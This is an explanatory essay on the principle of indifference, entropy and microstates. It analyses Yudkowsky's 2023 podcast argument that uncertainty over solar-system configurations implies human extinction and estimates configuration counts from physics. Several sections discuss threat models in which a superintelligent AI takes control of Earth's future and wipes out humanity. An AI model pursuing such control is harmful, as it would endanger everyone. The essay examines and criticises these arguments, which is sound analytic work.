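# Does complete uncertainty about the future mean treating every arrangement of the solar system as equally likely?

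## Priors, equal probabilities and what a configuration is

The principle of indifference is the rule of assigning equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to think any of them more likely than another. It is about three centuries old and works well for dice and cards, but it has long caused problems outside games of chance.

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, applied a version of the rule to the solar system. He suggested that a person who claims to be very unsure about the future might think that most arrangements of the solar system's molecules are equally probable. Humans are absent from nearly all of those arrangements, so this person would in effect be predicting human extinction. Whether that follows depends on a few ideas from probability theory, which are easier to explain with dice, cards and coins.

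### Priors and conditioning

An outcome space is the list of possibilities to which a person assigns probabilities. For one throw of a die, it has six members. The probabilities must follow three rules: none is negative, they add up to 1, and the probability of "this or that" is the sum of the two when they cannot both happen. Infinitely many assignments to the six faces satisfy these rules, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, and only one of them describes a fair die.

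A partition divides a set of possibilities into alternatives that don't overlap and leave nothing out. For a die roll, the six faces form one partition, "even" and "odd" form another, and "six" and "not six" form a third.

A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns before taking a given body of evidence into account. It can reflect earlier evidence, so the prior for today's evidence can draw on everything the person learned up to yesterday. To revise a prior by conditioning, the person discards the possibilities that the new evidence rules out, then rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose someone looks at a roll of a fair die and truthfully reports that the number is even. The report rules out 1, 3 and 5. The remaining faces, 2, 4 and 6, each had a probability of 1/6, for a total of 1/2, and dividing each 1/6 by 1/2 gives 1/3. In symbols, the probability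 of B given A is p(B|A) = p(A and B)/p(A).

The prior still affects the result after conditioning on evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of three machines in a factory that make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% respectively are faulty. An inspector picks up a faulty item and tries to work out which machine made it. Knowing the output figures, the inspector starts with priors of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and conditioning on the fault changes them to 20%, 20% and 60%. A second inspector, who knows the fault rates but not the output, gives each machine a prior of 1/3 and ends up with 40%, 20% and 40%. Both calculations are correct, but the results differ because the first inspector spread probability evenly over 6,000 items and the second spread it evenly over three machines.

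### The rule and where it came from

The principle of indifference assigns each of k alternatives a probability of 1/k when there is no reason to favour any of them. *The Principle of Indifference* traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713. Bernoulli argued that each ball in an urn is equally likely to be drawn because there is no reason why one should come out more readily than another. His nephew Daniel stated the idea more generally in 1738, when writing about two people who face identical risks. Pierre-Simon Laplace then made it the foundation of probability theory. In his 1814 essay, Laplace reduces a problem to "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which we are equally undecided. The probability of an event is then the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of cases.

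The principle of indifference is older than its name. Johannes von Kries wrote of a principle of insufficient reason in 1886. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought this traditional name clumsy and replaced it with "the principle of indifference" in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), and the new name is still used.

A well-known weakness of Laplace's version is that "equally possible" sounds like "equally probable", and if the two mean the same thing, the definition is circular. In Keynes's wording, alternatives are instead equally probable when the evidence gives no reason to prefer one of them.

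Applying the rule still takes judgment, as Keynes saw. People assume that the colour of a ball in an urn has no bearing on whether it is drawn, but it does if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and someone is drawing them with a magnet. So a person who applies the rule has already decided that the known differences between the alternatives are irrelevant. Keynes tightened the rule to make this explicit, requiring that any relevant evidence about one alternative be matched by evidence of the same form about the others.

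If one case happens three times as easily as the others, Bernoulli counts it as three cases. This amounts to looking for a finer partition on which equal shares make sense, as the first factory inspector did by counting items. Equal shares work only on a finite list, because on an infinite list they add up to more than 1 if they are positive and to 0 if they are zero.

A shuffled deck of cards is about the best case for applying the principle of indifference. Suppose a player gives the queen of hearts a 3/52 chance of being on top and the two of clubs a lower chance. Now imagine that the printer had swapped these two faces before the shuffle. The backs are identical and the faces don't affect the shuffle, so the player knows exactly as much about this deck as about the original and should assign the same probabilities. The queen should therefore still have a 3/52 chance. But the queen's face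 is now on the card that used to be the two, which the player gave a lower chance, and changing a card's face doesn't change its position in the deck. The only assignment that avoids this contradiction for every possible swap gives each card a 1/52 chance. By the same reasoning, each of the roughly 8 × 10^67 complete orderings of the deck should have the same probability.

Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, describes the principle as the everyday intuition behind trusting a balanced die and shuffling cards thoroughly. The swap argument explains why shuffling matters. A new deck comes in a fixed order, so the player knows something about the queen's position that isn't true of the two's, and swapping their faces would change the problem. The argument also fails for "queen of hearts" against "any other card", because the first is one card and the second is 51, so no relabelling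 can turn one into the other.

### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is. For a list of separate outcomes it is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the outcomes and an outcome with probability zero adds nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, arrived at the formula in the 1940s by asking what a measure of uncertainty should be like. Shannon wanted it to change smoothly with the probabilities and to grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. The third requirement was that splitting one choice into two successive choices should leave the total unchanged, once one weights the second choice by how often it comes up. Apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets all three conditions.

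Here are some distributions over four outcomes:

| Probabilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.85 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 |

No distribution over the four outcomes has higher entropy than the one in the last row. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = 1/(4p) for each outcome with positive probability, multiplying both sides by p, and adding over those outcomes gives H − ln 4 on the left and the sum of 1/4 − p on the right. That sum is at most zero, because it has at most four terms and the probabilities add to 1. So H is at most ln 4, which is 2 bits, with equality only if every p equals 1/4.

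The maximum-entropy prior is the most spread-out distribution that fits what a person knows. If the person knows only the list of possible outcomes, this prior gives each one equal probability, as does the principle of indifference. Under this method, someone who is sure that the first of four outcomes has probability 1/2 should divide the remainder equally among the other three, giving 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6. This distribution has an entropy of 1.79 bits, slightly more than the one in the fourth row of the table, which also gives the first outcome probability 1/2. This form of the calculation treats every item on the list as equally large, and that background weighting, called the base measure, is also a choice.

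### Configurations and macrostates

A configuration, which physicists call a microstate, specifies where every particle in a system is and, when the physics requires it, how each one moves. A macrostate is a coarse description that many configurations satisfy, such as "the room is warm" or "humans are alive". Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, connect microstates and macrostates through entropy, which in physics reflects how many alternatives remain after we record everything observable on the large scale.

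Two coins on a table are a small model of this. If only the side facing up matters, there are four configurations: HH, HT, TH and TT, where H is heads and T is tails. Counting heads without noting which coin shows them gives three macrostates.

| Macrostate | Configurations | Probability if configurations are equal | Probability if macrostates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | TT | 1/4 | 1/3 |
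| One head | HT, TH | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two heads | HH | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If every configuration is equally likely, macrostates with more configurations are more probable, by a margin that grows quickly with the size of the system. A hundred coins have about 1.3 × 10^30 configurations but only 101 macrostates, one for each possible number of heads. If all configurations are equally likely, the chance of getting 40 to 60 heads is about 96%, and the chance of a hundred heads is one in 1.3 × 10^30. Treating all macrostates as equally likely changes these chances to about 21% and one in 101. Someone using either assignment could say they have no idea how the coins lie.

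Maximising entropy does not settle which even spread is right, because the result depends on whether entropy is measured over configurations or macrostates. Measured over the four configurations of two coins, the even spread over configurations has 2 bits of entropy and the even spread over macrostates has 1.92. Measured over the three macrostates, the first has 1.5 bits and the second has 1.58.

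Keynes discussed the same choice for balls of two colours, calling the options "constitutions" (which ball has which colour) and "ratios" (how many of each). The principle alone permits either, and Keynes remarked that a firm believer in it will presumably take the one "which enters his mind first". He favoured constitutions. With four balls, there are six ways for half of them to be black and only four ways for a quarter of them to be. A person who knows this has different information about the two ratios, so the ratios fail the test of evidence of the same form. Keynes also proposed, as a general restriction, that the principle should not be applied to an alternative that one knows how to split into further possible alternatives of the same kind.

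This is a reasonable case for using the finest description available, and Swanson notes that statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many particles, takes equal probability for the microstates of an isolated system as its basic postulate. But being finest is not quite enough, as the two coins show. Suppose a person's knowledge would stay the same if the two coins changed places, and also if heads and tails changed names on both coins. The first symmetry makes HT and TH equally probable, and the second does the same for HH and TT. Neither connects HH with HT, so the even spread over macrostates, which gives HH, HT, TH and TT probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, is consistent with both symmetries. Giving each configuration a probability of 1/4 requires a third symmetry, that turning over one coin alone would make no difference to what the person knows. That is easy to grant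 for two coins tossed separately, but much harder if somebody may have laid them down on purpose, because people who arrange things often make them match.

The word "finest" also raises a practical difficulty, because positions in space can be divided without end. Keynes suggested dividing a line into some finite number of segments and treating those as the indivisible alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that it is unclear who decides how many segments there should be.

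Norton (2006) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. Anyone who does want a distribution has to choose a list of alternatives before the principle of indifference can assign probabilities to them, and being completely uncertain does not determine which list to use.

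## The 2023 exchange between Yudkowsky and Patel

Dwarkesh Patel hosts a long-form interview podcast, then called The Lunar Society. Yudkowsky recorded an episode the day after *Time* ran his article calling for a moratorium on further AI training runs. The episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), came out on 6 April and lasts a little over four hours. Patel looks for reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky rejects most of them. The remark about the solar system comes almost two and a half hours in, as an aside in an argument about how anyone can be confident about the future.

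### "But how are you sure?"

Patel had asked what to expect from the next few language models. Yudkowsky mostly answered that he didn't know whether progress would stall, continue smoothly or jump. He said that many of his successful predictions had come from telling confident people that they didn't know what they claimed to know. He then described what he called one of his big secret tricks. When people say that an AI could be good or evil, so it must be 50-50, he replies that one can be ignorant about a much wider space of possibilities, and that "good" is a fairly narrow part of it. This sounds like a startling prediction only to someone who was considering a narrow range of outcomes.

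Patel thought this earned Yudkowsky credit only as a calm, agnostic forecaster. He said that to forecast the death of humanity, you have to show that you have a theory that lets you forecast much better than other people.

Yudkowsky answered that it was "all about the ignorance prior", by which he meant knowing which space to have maximum entropy over. If somebody claims to be very unsure, he said, he might reply that they must then expect "most possible molecular configurations of the solar system" to be equally probable. Most of those configurations contain no humans, so he argued that being very unsure "looks like predicting with probability nearly one that the humans are all gone".

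In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone who is very unsure about the future gives every molecular configuration of the solar system the same probability.
2. If every configuration has the same probability, the probability that humans are alive is the share of configurations in which humans are alive.
3. Humans are alive in almost none of the configurations.
4. So someone who is very unsure about the future gives extinction a probability close to 1.

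Patel disputed neither premise 2, which is arithmetic, nor premise 3, which is physics. He rejected premise 1, saying that he agreed "by that metric" but that equal probability for all atomic configurations didn't seem like the most reasonable prior. Yudkowsky immediately offered an amended version that spread probability evenly over the things an AI might try to maximise.

The premise above replaces Yudkowsky's "most" with "every", which is also how Patel understood him. The argument needs "every". Suppose someone spreads a probability of 1% evenly over the configurations without humans and assigns the other 99% to those with humans. Most configurations are then equally probable, because most contain no humans, but the chance of extinction is only 1%.

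### Two ways to read it

The passage fails if it is read as a forecast that we will almost certainly die because we know very little. People who say they have no idea what this century will bring do not mean that Mars may well be gone within days, yet if every configuration of the solar system were equally likely, Mars would be as sure to disappear as people.

One can also read the exchange as showing that "I am very unsure" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the set of possibilities. Someone who spreads probability evenly over "humans alive" and "humans not alive" gets a 50% chance that humans are not alive. Someone who spreads it evenly over arrangements of the solar system gets nearly 100%. Both are as unsure as they can be over their own set of possibilities, and neither can use that fact to show that the other is overconfident.

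The transcript supports the second reading. Yudkowsky presents the claim about molecules as something he might say to another person, and he immediately qualifies it: "it's not actually that bad, but it illustrates the point". It isn't clear whether "it" means humanity's prospects or the argument, but either way he is using the example as an illustration. He aims it at people who ask "But how are you sure?" and so, in his view, miss the real skill. He says that everyone is very unsure, and that the question to ask is "what is the space under which you are unsure?"

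Still, Yudkowsky predicts extinction, and a few minutes later he says that in a few places one can wrench something that sounds like an answer out of one's ignorance. So he thinks this kind of argument works over some better-chosen space. The molecule example shows only that the choice of space can decide the answer. It gives no reason to prefer the space Yudkowsky wants, and his question is as much a problem for him as for anyone who says 50-50.

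### Antipredictions

The idea goes back at least to *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (Yudkowsky, December 2008), which described a kind of claim he called an antiprediction. Yudkowsky argued that our narrow experience distorts our sense of how large the various possibilities are, so a claim can sound bold even when it stays close to a maximum-entropy prior.

Yudkowsky's main example came from a news story about a new national lottery in Australia. A reporter asked a man on the street what his odds of winning were, and he answered, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." Yudkowsky said the man had applied the principle of indifference to the partition "win" and "not win", when he should have applied it to the possible combinations of balls. "Win" covers only one of the millions of combinations, though it sounds as simple as "not win". The antiprediction is "You won't win the lottery."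 Someone who demands to know how you can be so certain of this is focusing far too much on one small possibility.

*Antiprediction*, an encyclopedia-style entry by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues, has an example about speed. Suppose we know so little about a process that it could take anything from nanoseconds to centuries, with each order of magnitude equally likely. It is then very unlikely to take one to three years. The range from a nanosecond to a century spans about 18.5 orders of magnitude, and one to three years covers about half of one, so the chance is under 3%.

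In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about AI. He wrote that if an AI running on 2-gigahertz processors can improve itself explosively, it will probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the region in between isn't a very wide target. At two billion operations a second, those numbers of operations would take about six days and 160 years. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and it depends entirely on counting in orders of magnitude.

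The other examples concern aliens. Television aliens tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. Such bodies are a tiny fraction of possible body plans, so "they won't look like humans" is an antiprediction. Yudkowsky said the same of "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor", which he regarded as merely placing the aliens outside a narrow region of possible minds. It sounds like a specific claim about a missing trait because every mind we know well has a sense of humor.

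In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman disagreed about humour. He argued that traits useful to many kinds of creature will recur, and that if such traits exist, humans probably have a good share of them. Rhyme, he pointed out, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound alike, even though rhyme looks like a human quirk.

A single example can move a forecast a long way from an even spread. Suppose, for illustration, that one trait in a hundred is common, meaning that 90% of intelligent species have it, and that each of the other traits is found in only 1% of species. Before we look at any species, the chance that the next one has some particular trait is about 2%. Then we learn that humans have the trait. The chance that it is a common one rises from 1% to about 48%, and the chance that the next species has it rises to about 43%. The effect is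 smaller if there are more rare traits for each common one. It is also smaller for a detailed trait such as "five fingers on each hand", which is much more likely to be rare than "some way of gripping things".

Another commenter answered Shulman that evolution probably has many other ways to solve whatever problem humour solves, and asked what use humour would be to a mind that isn't social. The reply is fair, but like Shulman's comment, it is about how evolution works and no longer about counting points in a space. A third commenter objected to the space itself, arguing that we learn nothing about which minds anyone could build out of atoms by drawing axes labelled "humorous" and "conceptual".

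### Why the lottery answer is right

Yudkowsky returned to the lottery about two hours and thirty-three minutes into the podcast. Patel had complained that Yudkowsky's theory makes one prediction, the most extreme in the world, and no predictions about what happens before then. Yudkowsky replied that an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, you can expect AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, to beat you without knowing its moves. He then compared his critics to people who think they are equally likely to win or lose the lottery, and who ask where anyone gets the "strange certainty" that they will lose. He said the whole difference is that "you are putting your maximum entropy over a different probability space".

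He is right about the lottery because we know how the draw works, not because he chose a space with more members. A lottery that draws six balls from 49 allows 13,983,816 combinations. The machine tumbles balls of the same size and weight, and the numbers painted on them don't affect which ones come out. The swap argument for a shuffled deck therefore works here too, with numbers on balls in place of faces on cards, and it gives each combination a chance of about one in 14 million. It doesn't support 50-50 odds, because no swap of numbers turns "win" into "not win".

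The case is weaker without knowledge of the machine. If a technician has put lead in some of the balls, the combinations are no longer equally likely, and someone who knows which balls are weighted should bet accordingly. If a stranger hands you a raffle ticket and you have no idea whether the raffle sold three tickets or three million, "win or lose" is still a poor partition to spread probability over, but you have no basis for choosing a better one. The man on the street went wrong because he ignored how lotteries work, which he knew or could easily have found out.

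Next year's arrangement of the solar system develops from this year's under the laws of physics, and nearly all conceivable arrangements are out of reach in that time. No process mixes all the matter between the Sun and Neptune and draws out an arrangement at random, as a lottery machine draws numbers. Molecular collisions do something like this mixing in a small sealed container, but planets keep to their orbits, and living things use energy to avoid being mixed with their surroundings.

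Other arguments that count possibilities have the same gap. In an essay on counting arguments and AI, segyges discusses the No Free Lunch theorems, which prove that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Optimisers routinely work in practice, even though the theorems seem to suggest that no algorithm is any good. As segyges points out, the average would only matter if the problems people want to solve were drawn at random from all possible problems, and they aren't.

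Yudkowsky told Patel that an alien who had watched 10,000 planets go through what Earth is going through would have a good idea of the range of results. In 2008 he had written that if he had seen the outcome of a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about that instead. Such records would justify a distribution over outcomes, just as knowing how the lottery machine works justifies one over combinations. We have no such records, and he acknowledged that we are guessing "much more blindly" than the alien would.

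AlphaGo is another example. We expect it to win because it has beaten strong players, and that record would be equally strong evidence if winning positions were only a small share of all board positions.

### "It stays like it is"

About two hours and thirty-five minutes in, Patel began to list his reasons for not being convinced, starting with a general distrust of reasoning from first principles that ends in wild conclusions. Yudkowsky asked whether everything in the solar system would then end up in a random configuration. Patel answered that it could also stay the way it is, and that anyone who expects something else needs very good reasons, "ironclad" ones if the change is very large. His default is a persistence forecast, meaning that he expects things to stay roughly as they are unless there is a specific reason to expect a change.

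Yudkowsky said he hardly knew how to respond. He described everything Patel thinks of as normal as a "tiny flash" in a universe 13.8 billion years old. It occupies part of the surface of one planet, he said, and has changed enormously over the last 20,000 years or so. He asked why anyone would expect things to go on as they are.

That reply contains several arguments. How small the place is has little to do with whether the people in it will survive, since a small thing can last as long as a large one. How short the time is has some bearing, because having existed for only a moment is weak evidence that something will last for ages. 20,000 years is about a millionth of the age of the universe, but that would only make humans likely to be absent at a moment picked at random from cosmic history, and next year is not picked at random.

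The rate of change is the best of the three points. It is evidence against expecting life to stay normal, but much weaker evidence against expecting humans to stay alive, since humans survived those 20,000 years even as hunting gave way to farming and people took up writing and factory work. Someone who forecasts persistence therefore has to say what will persist and for how long, just as someone who claims complete uncertainty has to say which space of possibilities they are uncertain over.

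Patel replied that Yudkowsky's argument proved too much. A theologian could defend a prediction of the rapture, the sudden taking up of believers into heaven, by pointing out how wild the history of civilisation has already been. Patel would answer that the rapture is much wilder. Yudkowsky said that the rapture violates the laws of physics and that he wasn't proposing anything that did.

So Patel changed the example to one that doesn't obviously break any physical laws. In it, someone who has read about molecular machines says that once people build them, there is a 99% chance that self-copying ones will turn the whole world into goo. Yudkowsky replied that something like this had already happened with life. He added that the comparison would be more persuasive to someone who did not already expect such machines to take things apart fairly soon. He asked whether Patel expected the future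 to be normal. Patel said no. He expected any given vision of the future to be wrong, and he did not think that one kind of past weirdness was evidence for a completely different kind.

Then Yudkowsky sketched a history of the universe. At first it holds mostly stable things that form by accident and persist. Then something that copies itself arises by accident, and the world fills up with life. Eventually copying and mutation produce something intelligent enough to design other intelligent things, and from then on the world is full of designed things. He asked whether Patel believed the long run looks like this, and Patel said yes. Yudkowsky replied that the scepticism Patel had used against the rapture would then also disprove something Patel believed and probably found obvious.

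Patel conceded that this was "actually a really good point", adding that it left open how and when such a change happens. This concession means he can no longer dismiss a forecast just because it is much stranger than the present. But he had always allowed exceptions for good reasons, and he evidently thinks there are good reasons to expect intelligent things to design other intelligent things. He didn't grant that all configurations are equally likely, or that a world full of designed intelligence has no humans in it.

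Yudkowsky also predicts that some things will stay the same. Later in the conversation, he says he has little hope that governments will halt AI development and then use the time well, because "I expect things to continue on largely as they have." He treats the present as the default when he sees nothing strong enough to change it. He and Patel disagree about whether superintelligence is strong enough to overturn the default of human survival, and no rule for reasoning under ignorance can settle the question.

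### The ice cube and the purple whales

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who works with him on the dangers of AI, returned to the lottery in "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", the introduction to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that we can't know which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but that "all that uncertainty adds up" to a strong prediction that you won't win. Quirk quotes this passage with approval in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* The book then adds that nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it goes into a glass of hot water, but the ice cube will almost certainly melt.

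This is a better example than the solar system, because heat flows from the water into the ice and breaks up the crystal. But the prediction also depends on knowing that the water is hot. In a freezer the same ice cube stays frozen, even though its molecules still have far more liquid arrangements than frozen ones.

Quirk objects to the book's tone. The comparison with physics suggests the confidence people have in natural laws, which comes across as smug to a reader who doesn't already agree. Quirk also lists the book's other "easy calls", which include a lottery ticket losing, superhuman AI causing human extinction, and Vesna Vulović dying in a plane crash in 1972. Vulović survived, and the book cites her case to show that easy calls can fail. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to. The exact figure hardly matters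 to Quirk, who thinks nobody should build a superintelligence whether the risk is 10% or 90%.

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a reader who has heard both hopeful and frightening stories about AI and settles on a medium-sized probability. They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One could fill a book with stories in which that happens and another with stories in which it doesn't, but the truth would not therefore lie halfway between them. They write that the outcome is too narrow to come about unless the dominant forces steering the world are trying to produce it. They think the same is true of superintelligent AI producing a good future for humans.

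A more ordinary forecast is that in two hundred years there will be some whales, none of them purple. This too covers only a tiny share of the ways to arrange the solar system's molecules, but it is reasonable because whales already exist and reproduce. So the purple whales are absurd because we know of nothing that would lead to them, and the tiny share can't be the whole reason. Human survival has something in common with each forecast. Like ordinary whales, humans already exist and reproduce. But if a superintelligence came to control what happens on Earth, the processes that have kept humans going might no longer determine whether they survive, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would happen. Their argument is about what would control the outcome, which the 2023 remark about molecules leaves out.

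Others have argued that great uncertainty should not reassure us, without claiming that it proves disaster. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that we should go ahead. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everybody, and conclude that the risk is 1%. That conclusion holds only if the items are equally specific and equally likely, which nobody has checked. Past cases don't settle the question either. A hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have not killed humanity, but Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species arose from an earlier one, and says that the newcomers wiped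 out their predecessors every time.

Alexander does allow one default, a probability of 50% for a statement you are totally uncertain about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". This uses the lottery man's partition, a statement and its denial, but it is defensible here because the words mean nothing, so there is no information to ignore. Even then, it works for only one statement at a time, since "most bloxors are red", "most are blue" and "most are green" can't each have a probability of 50%. The word "extinction" does have a meaning, and Alexander reached his own estimate of 33% for extinction from AI by thinking about the question at length.

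*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) argues that not understanding a system is a reason for pessimism when the system fails by default. Modern aircraft succeed by default, so a disaster usually takes several failures at once, but a new computer program fails by default, and fixing the first bug only uncovers the second. A commenter objected that claiming "failure by default" requires a model of what an accident with AI would be like, and that the usual model, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal, is itself disputed. According to the reply, the claim does need a model, but the detailed case for one didn't fit into the post.

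## Counting the arrangements of the solar system

Patel accepted that humans are absent from nearly every configuration of the solar system, and the arithmetic supports this. The same arithmetic applies to planets, paperclips and computers.

### Fifty atoms on a hundred sites

A row of 100 sites, each with room for one atom, can hold 50 identical atoms in 100!/(50! × 50!) ways, or about 1.01 × 10^29. Exactly one of these arrangements has every atom in the left half, because the 50 atoms fill all 50 sites there. If every arrangement has the same probability, the chance that all the atoms are on the left is about one in 10^29.

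A looser description covers more arrangements. The number of arrangements with exactly 40 atoms on the left is the number of ways to fill 40 of the 50 left-hand sites multiplied by the number of ways to fill 10 of the 50 on the right. Adding the counts for 41 through 50 shows that the left half holds 40 or more atoms in about one arrangement in 900 million. It holds between 20 and 30 in 97% of arrangements.

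The total grows very quickly as the row gets longer:

| Atoms | Sites | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 252 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^299 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^3008 |

N atoms on 2N sites can be arranged in close to 4^N/√(πN) ways. Each further atom multiplies this number by almost 4, which adds about 0.6 to the exponent when the number is written as a power of 10. A gram of hydrogen has about 6 × 10^23 atoms, which gives an exponent of about 3.6 × 10^23. Ordinary corrections are negligible at this scale, since making an outcome a billion times more likely lowers the exponent by only 9.

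### One person between the Sun and Neptune

The following is a rough estimate, not a published result. It assumes that the atoms of the Sun, which has nearly all the mass of the solar system, are scattered at random through a sphere that reaches to Neptune's orbit. The aim is to estimate the chance that some body-sized part of the sphere contains as many atoms as a person.

In *Entropy, Gravity, and an Apparent Violation of the Second Law*, Pinochet and Sonnino (2026) treat the Sun as pure hydrogen and get 1.19 × 10^57 atoms. Neptune is about 4.5 × 10^12 metres from the Sun, so a sphere centred on the Sun and reaching Neptune has a volume of about 3.8 × 10^38 cubic metres. A 70-kilogram person takes up about 0.07 cubic metres and has about 7 × 10^27 atoms. If the Sun's atoms were scattered throughout the sphere, a body-sized part of it would contain 2 × 10^17 atoms on average, so a person's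 atoms are about 3 × 10^10 times more tightly packed than the scattered gas.

1. The chance that one particular atom lands in one particular body-sized volume is 0.07 divided by 3.8 × 10^38, or 1.8 × 10^−40.
2. The chance that a particular set of 7 × 10^27 atoms all land there is that number raised to the power 7 × 10^27.
3. Any set of that size will do. The number of ways to choose n atoms out of N is close to (eN/n)^n when n is large but much smaller than N, where e is about 2.718. Here that comes to (4.6 × 10^29)^(7 × 10^27).
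4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives (8.5 × 10^−11)^(7 × 10^27), which is about 1 in 10^(7 × 10^28).
5. The volume could be anywhere in the sphere. Even if we count positions a tenth of a nanometre apart as different, there are only about 4 × 10^68 of them, which takes less than 69 off an exponent of 7 × 10^28.

The chance is therefore on the order of 1 in 10^(10^29). Written out, 10^(10^29) would have about ten digits for every atom in a human body.

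The inputs are rough, but the answer barely depends on them. A sphere ten times as wide would raise the exponent to about 9 × 10^28, and one a tenth as wide would lower it to about 5 × 10^28. The estimate also allows atoms of any element. About a quarter of the atoms in a body are oxygen and an eighth are carbon, but together they make up less than a thousandth of the Sun's atoms. Requiring the right elements raises the exponent by roughly another tenth. Requiring the atoms to form a living body makes the chance smaller still.

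### From entropy to fractions

Physicists seldom count arrangements one by one, because they can calculate the number from entropy. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, starts from the formula on Ludwig Boltzmann's tombstone, S = k log W. Here S is thermodynamic entropy, which engineers work out from heat and temperature, and W is the number of configurations consistent with a macrostate. The logarithm is natural, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.

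If one macrostate contains nearly all the configurations, its entropy is close to the maximum. A macrostate whose entropy is lower by ΔS then contains a fraction of about

e^(−ΔS/k)

of all configurations. For the row of sites, the state with every atom on the left has W = 1 and so zero entropy. The maximum is k times the logarithm of 10^29, or about 67k, and e^(−67) is about 10^−29, as before.

The rule also works with laboratory figures. Pinochet and Sonnino calculate that a mole of gas, about 6 × 10^23 molecules, gains 5.76 joules per kelvin of entropy when it expands freely into twice the volume. Dividing by k gives 4.2 × 10^23, so all the molecules are in the original half in a fraction e^(−4.2 × 10^23) of the gas's configurations, which equals 1/2 multiplied by itself once for each molecule. Because k is so small, each joule per kelvin of missing entropy divides the fraction by about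 10^(3 × 10^22).

### What gravity does to the count

The estimate for a person leaves out the forces between atoms. If we count only positions, the Sun is even less likely than a person. The chance that all its atoms would be in a volume as small as the Sun's is about 1 in 10^(1.4 × 10^58). Yet clouds of gas do collapse into stars without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. When atoms attract each other, a configuration therefore has to include their motion as well as their positions.

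When gravity pulls a cloud together, its atoms have less room but move faster, so the range of possible positions shrinks while the range of possible velocities grows. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. A common view, which Sheldon Goldstein states in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, is that clumped states of gravitating matter have larger entropy than spread-out ones. He adds that black holes have the most.

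Wallace (2009), in *Gravity, Entropy, and Cosmology*, argues that this is wrong for most clumped matter. In Wallace's model, even a uniform cloud that starts at absolute zero reaches its highest entropy when it has shrunk to half its original radius. If it shrinks further, its particles lose more entropy from having less room than they gain from moving faster. Real clouds shrink much further because they give off heat, and the escaping radiation gains more entropy than the gas loses. Pinochet and Sonnino calculate both amounts for a young star that contracts from three times the Sun's present radius to the present one. The gas loses 2.7 × 10^34 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the radiation carries off 1.9 × 10^37, about 700 times as much. A fair count of the solar system's arrangements therefore has to include radiation as well as matter.

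With black holes, the collapsed object itself has the enormous entropy. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, use a range of 11 to 21 k for each proton or neutron in stars of about the Sun's mass, which comes to between 1.3 and 2.5 × 10^58 k for the Sun. Mottola (2011), in *New Horizons in Gravity*, puts the Sun at about 2 × 10^58 k and a black hole of the same mass at 1.05 × 10^77 k. By the rule above, for each configuration in which this matter is a star like the Sun, there are about 10^(4.6 × 10^76) in which it is a black hole. (Mottola gives a factor of exp(10^19), but that uses the ratio of the two entropies where the formula needs the difference.)

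Accounting for gravity does not make humans any more likely. The entropy of a black hole is 4πkGM²/(ħc), where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. If the solar system were one black hole, taking out 70 kilograms to make a person would lower the entropy by about 7 × 10^48 k. The chance of finding a person beside the hole would then be about 1 in 10^(3 × 10^48), far smaller than the chance of finding one in the scattered gas.

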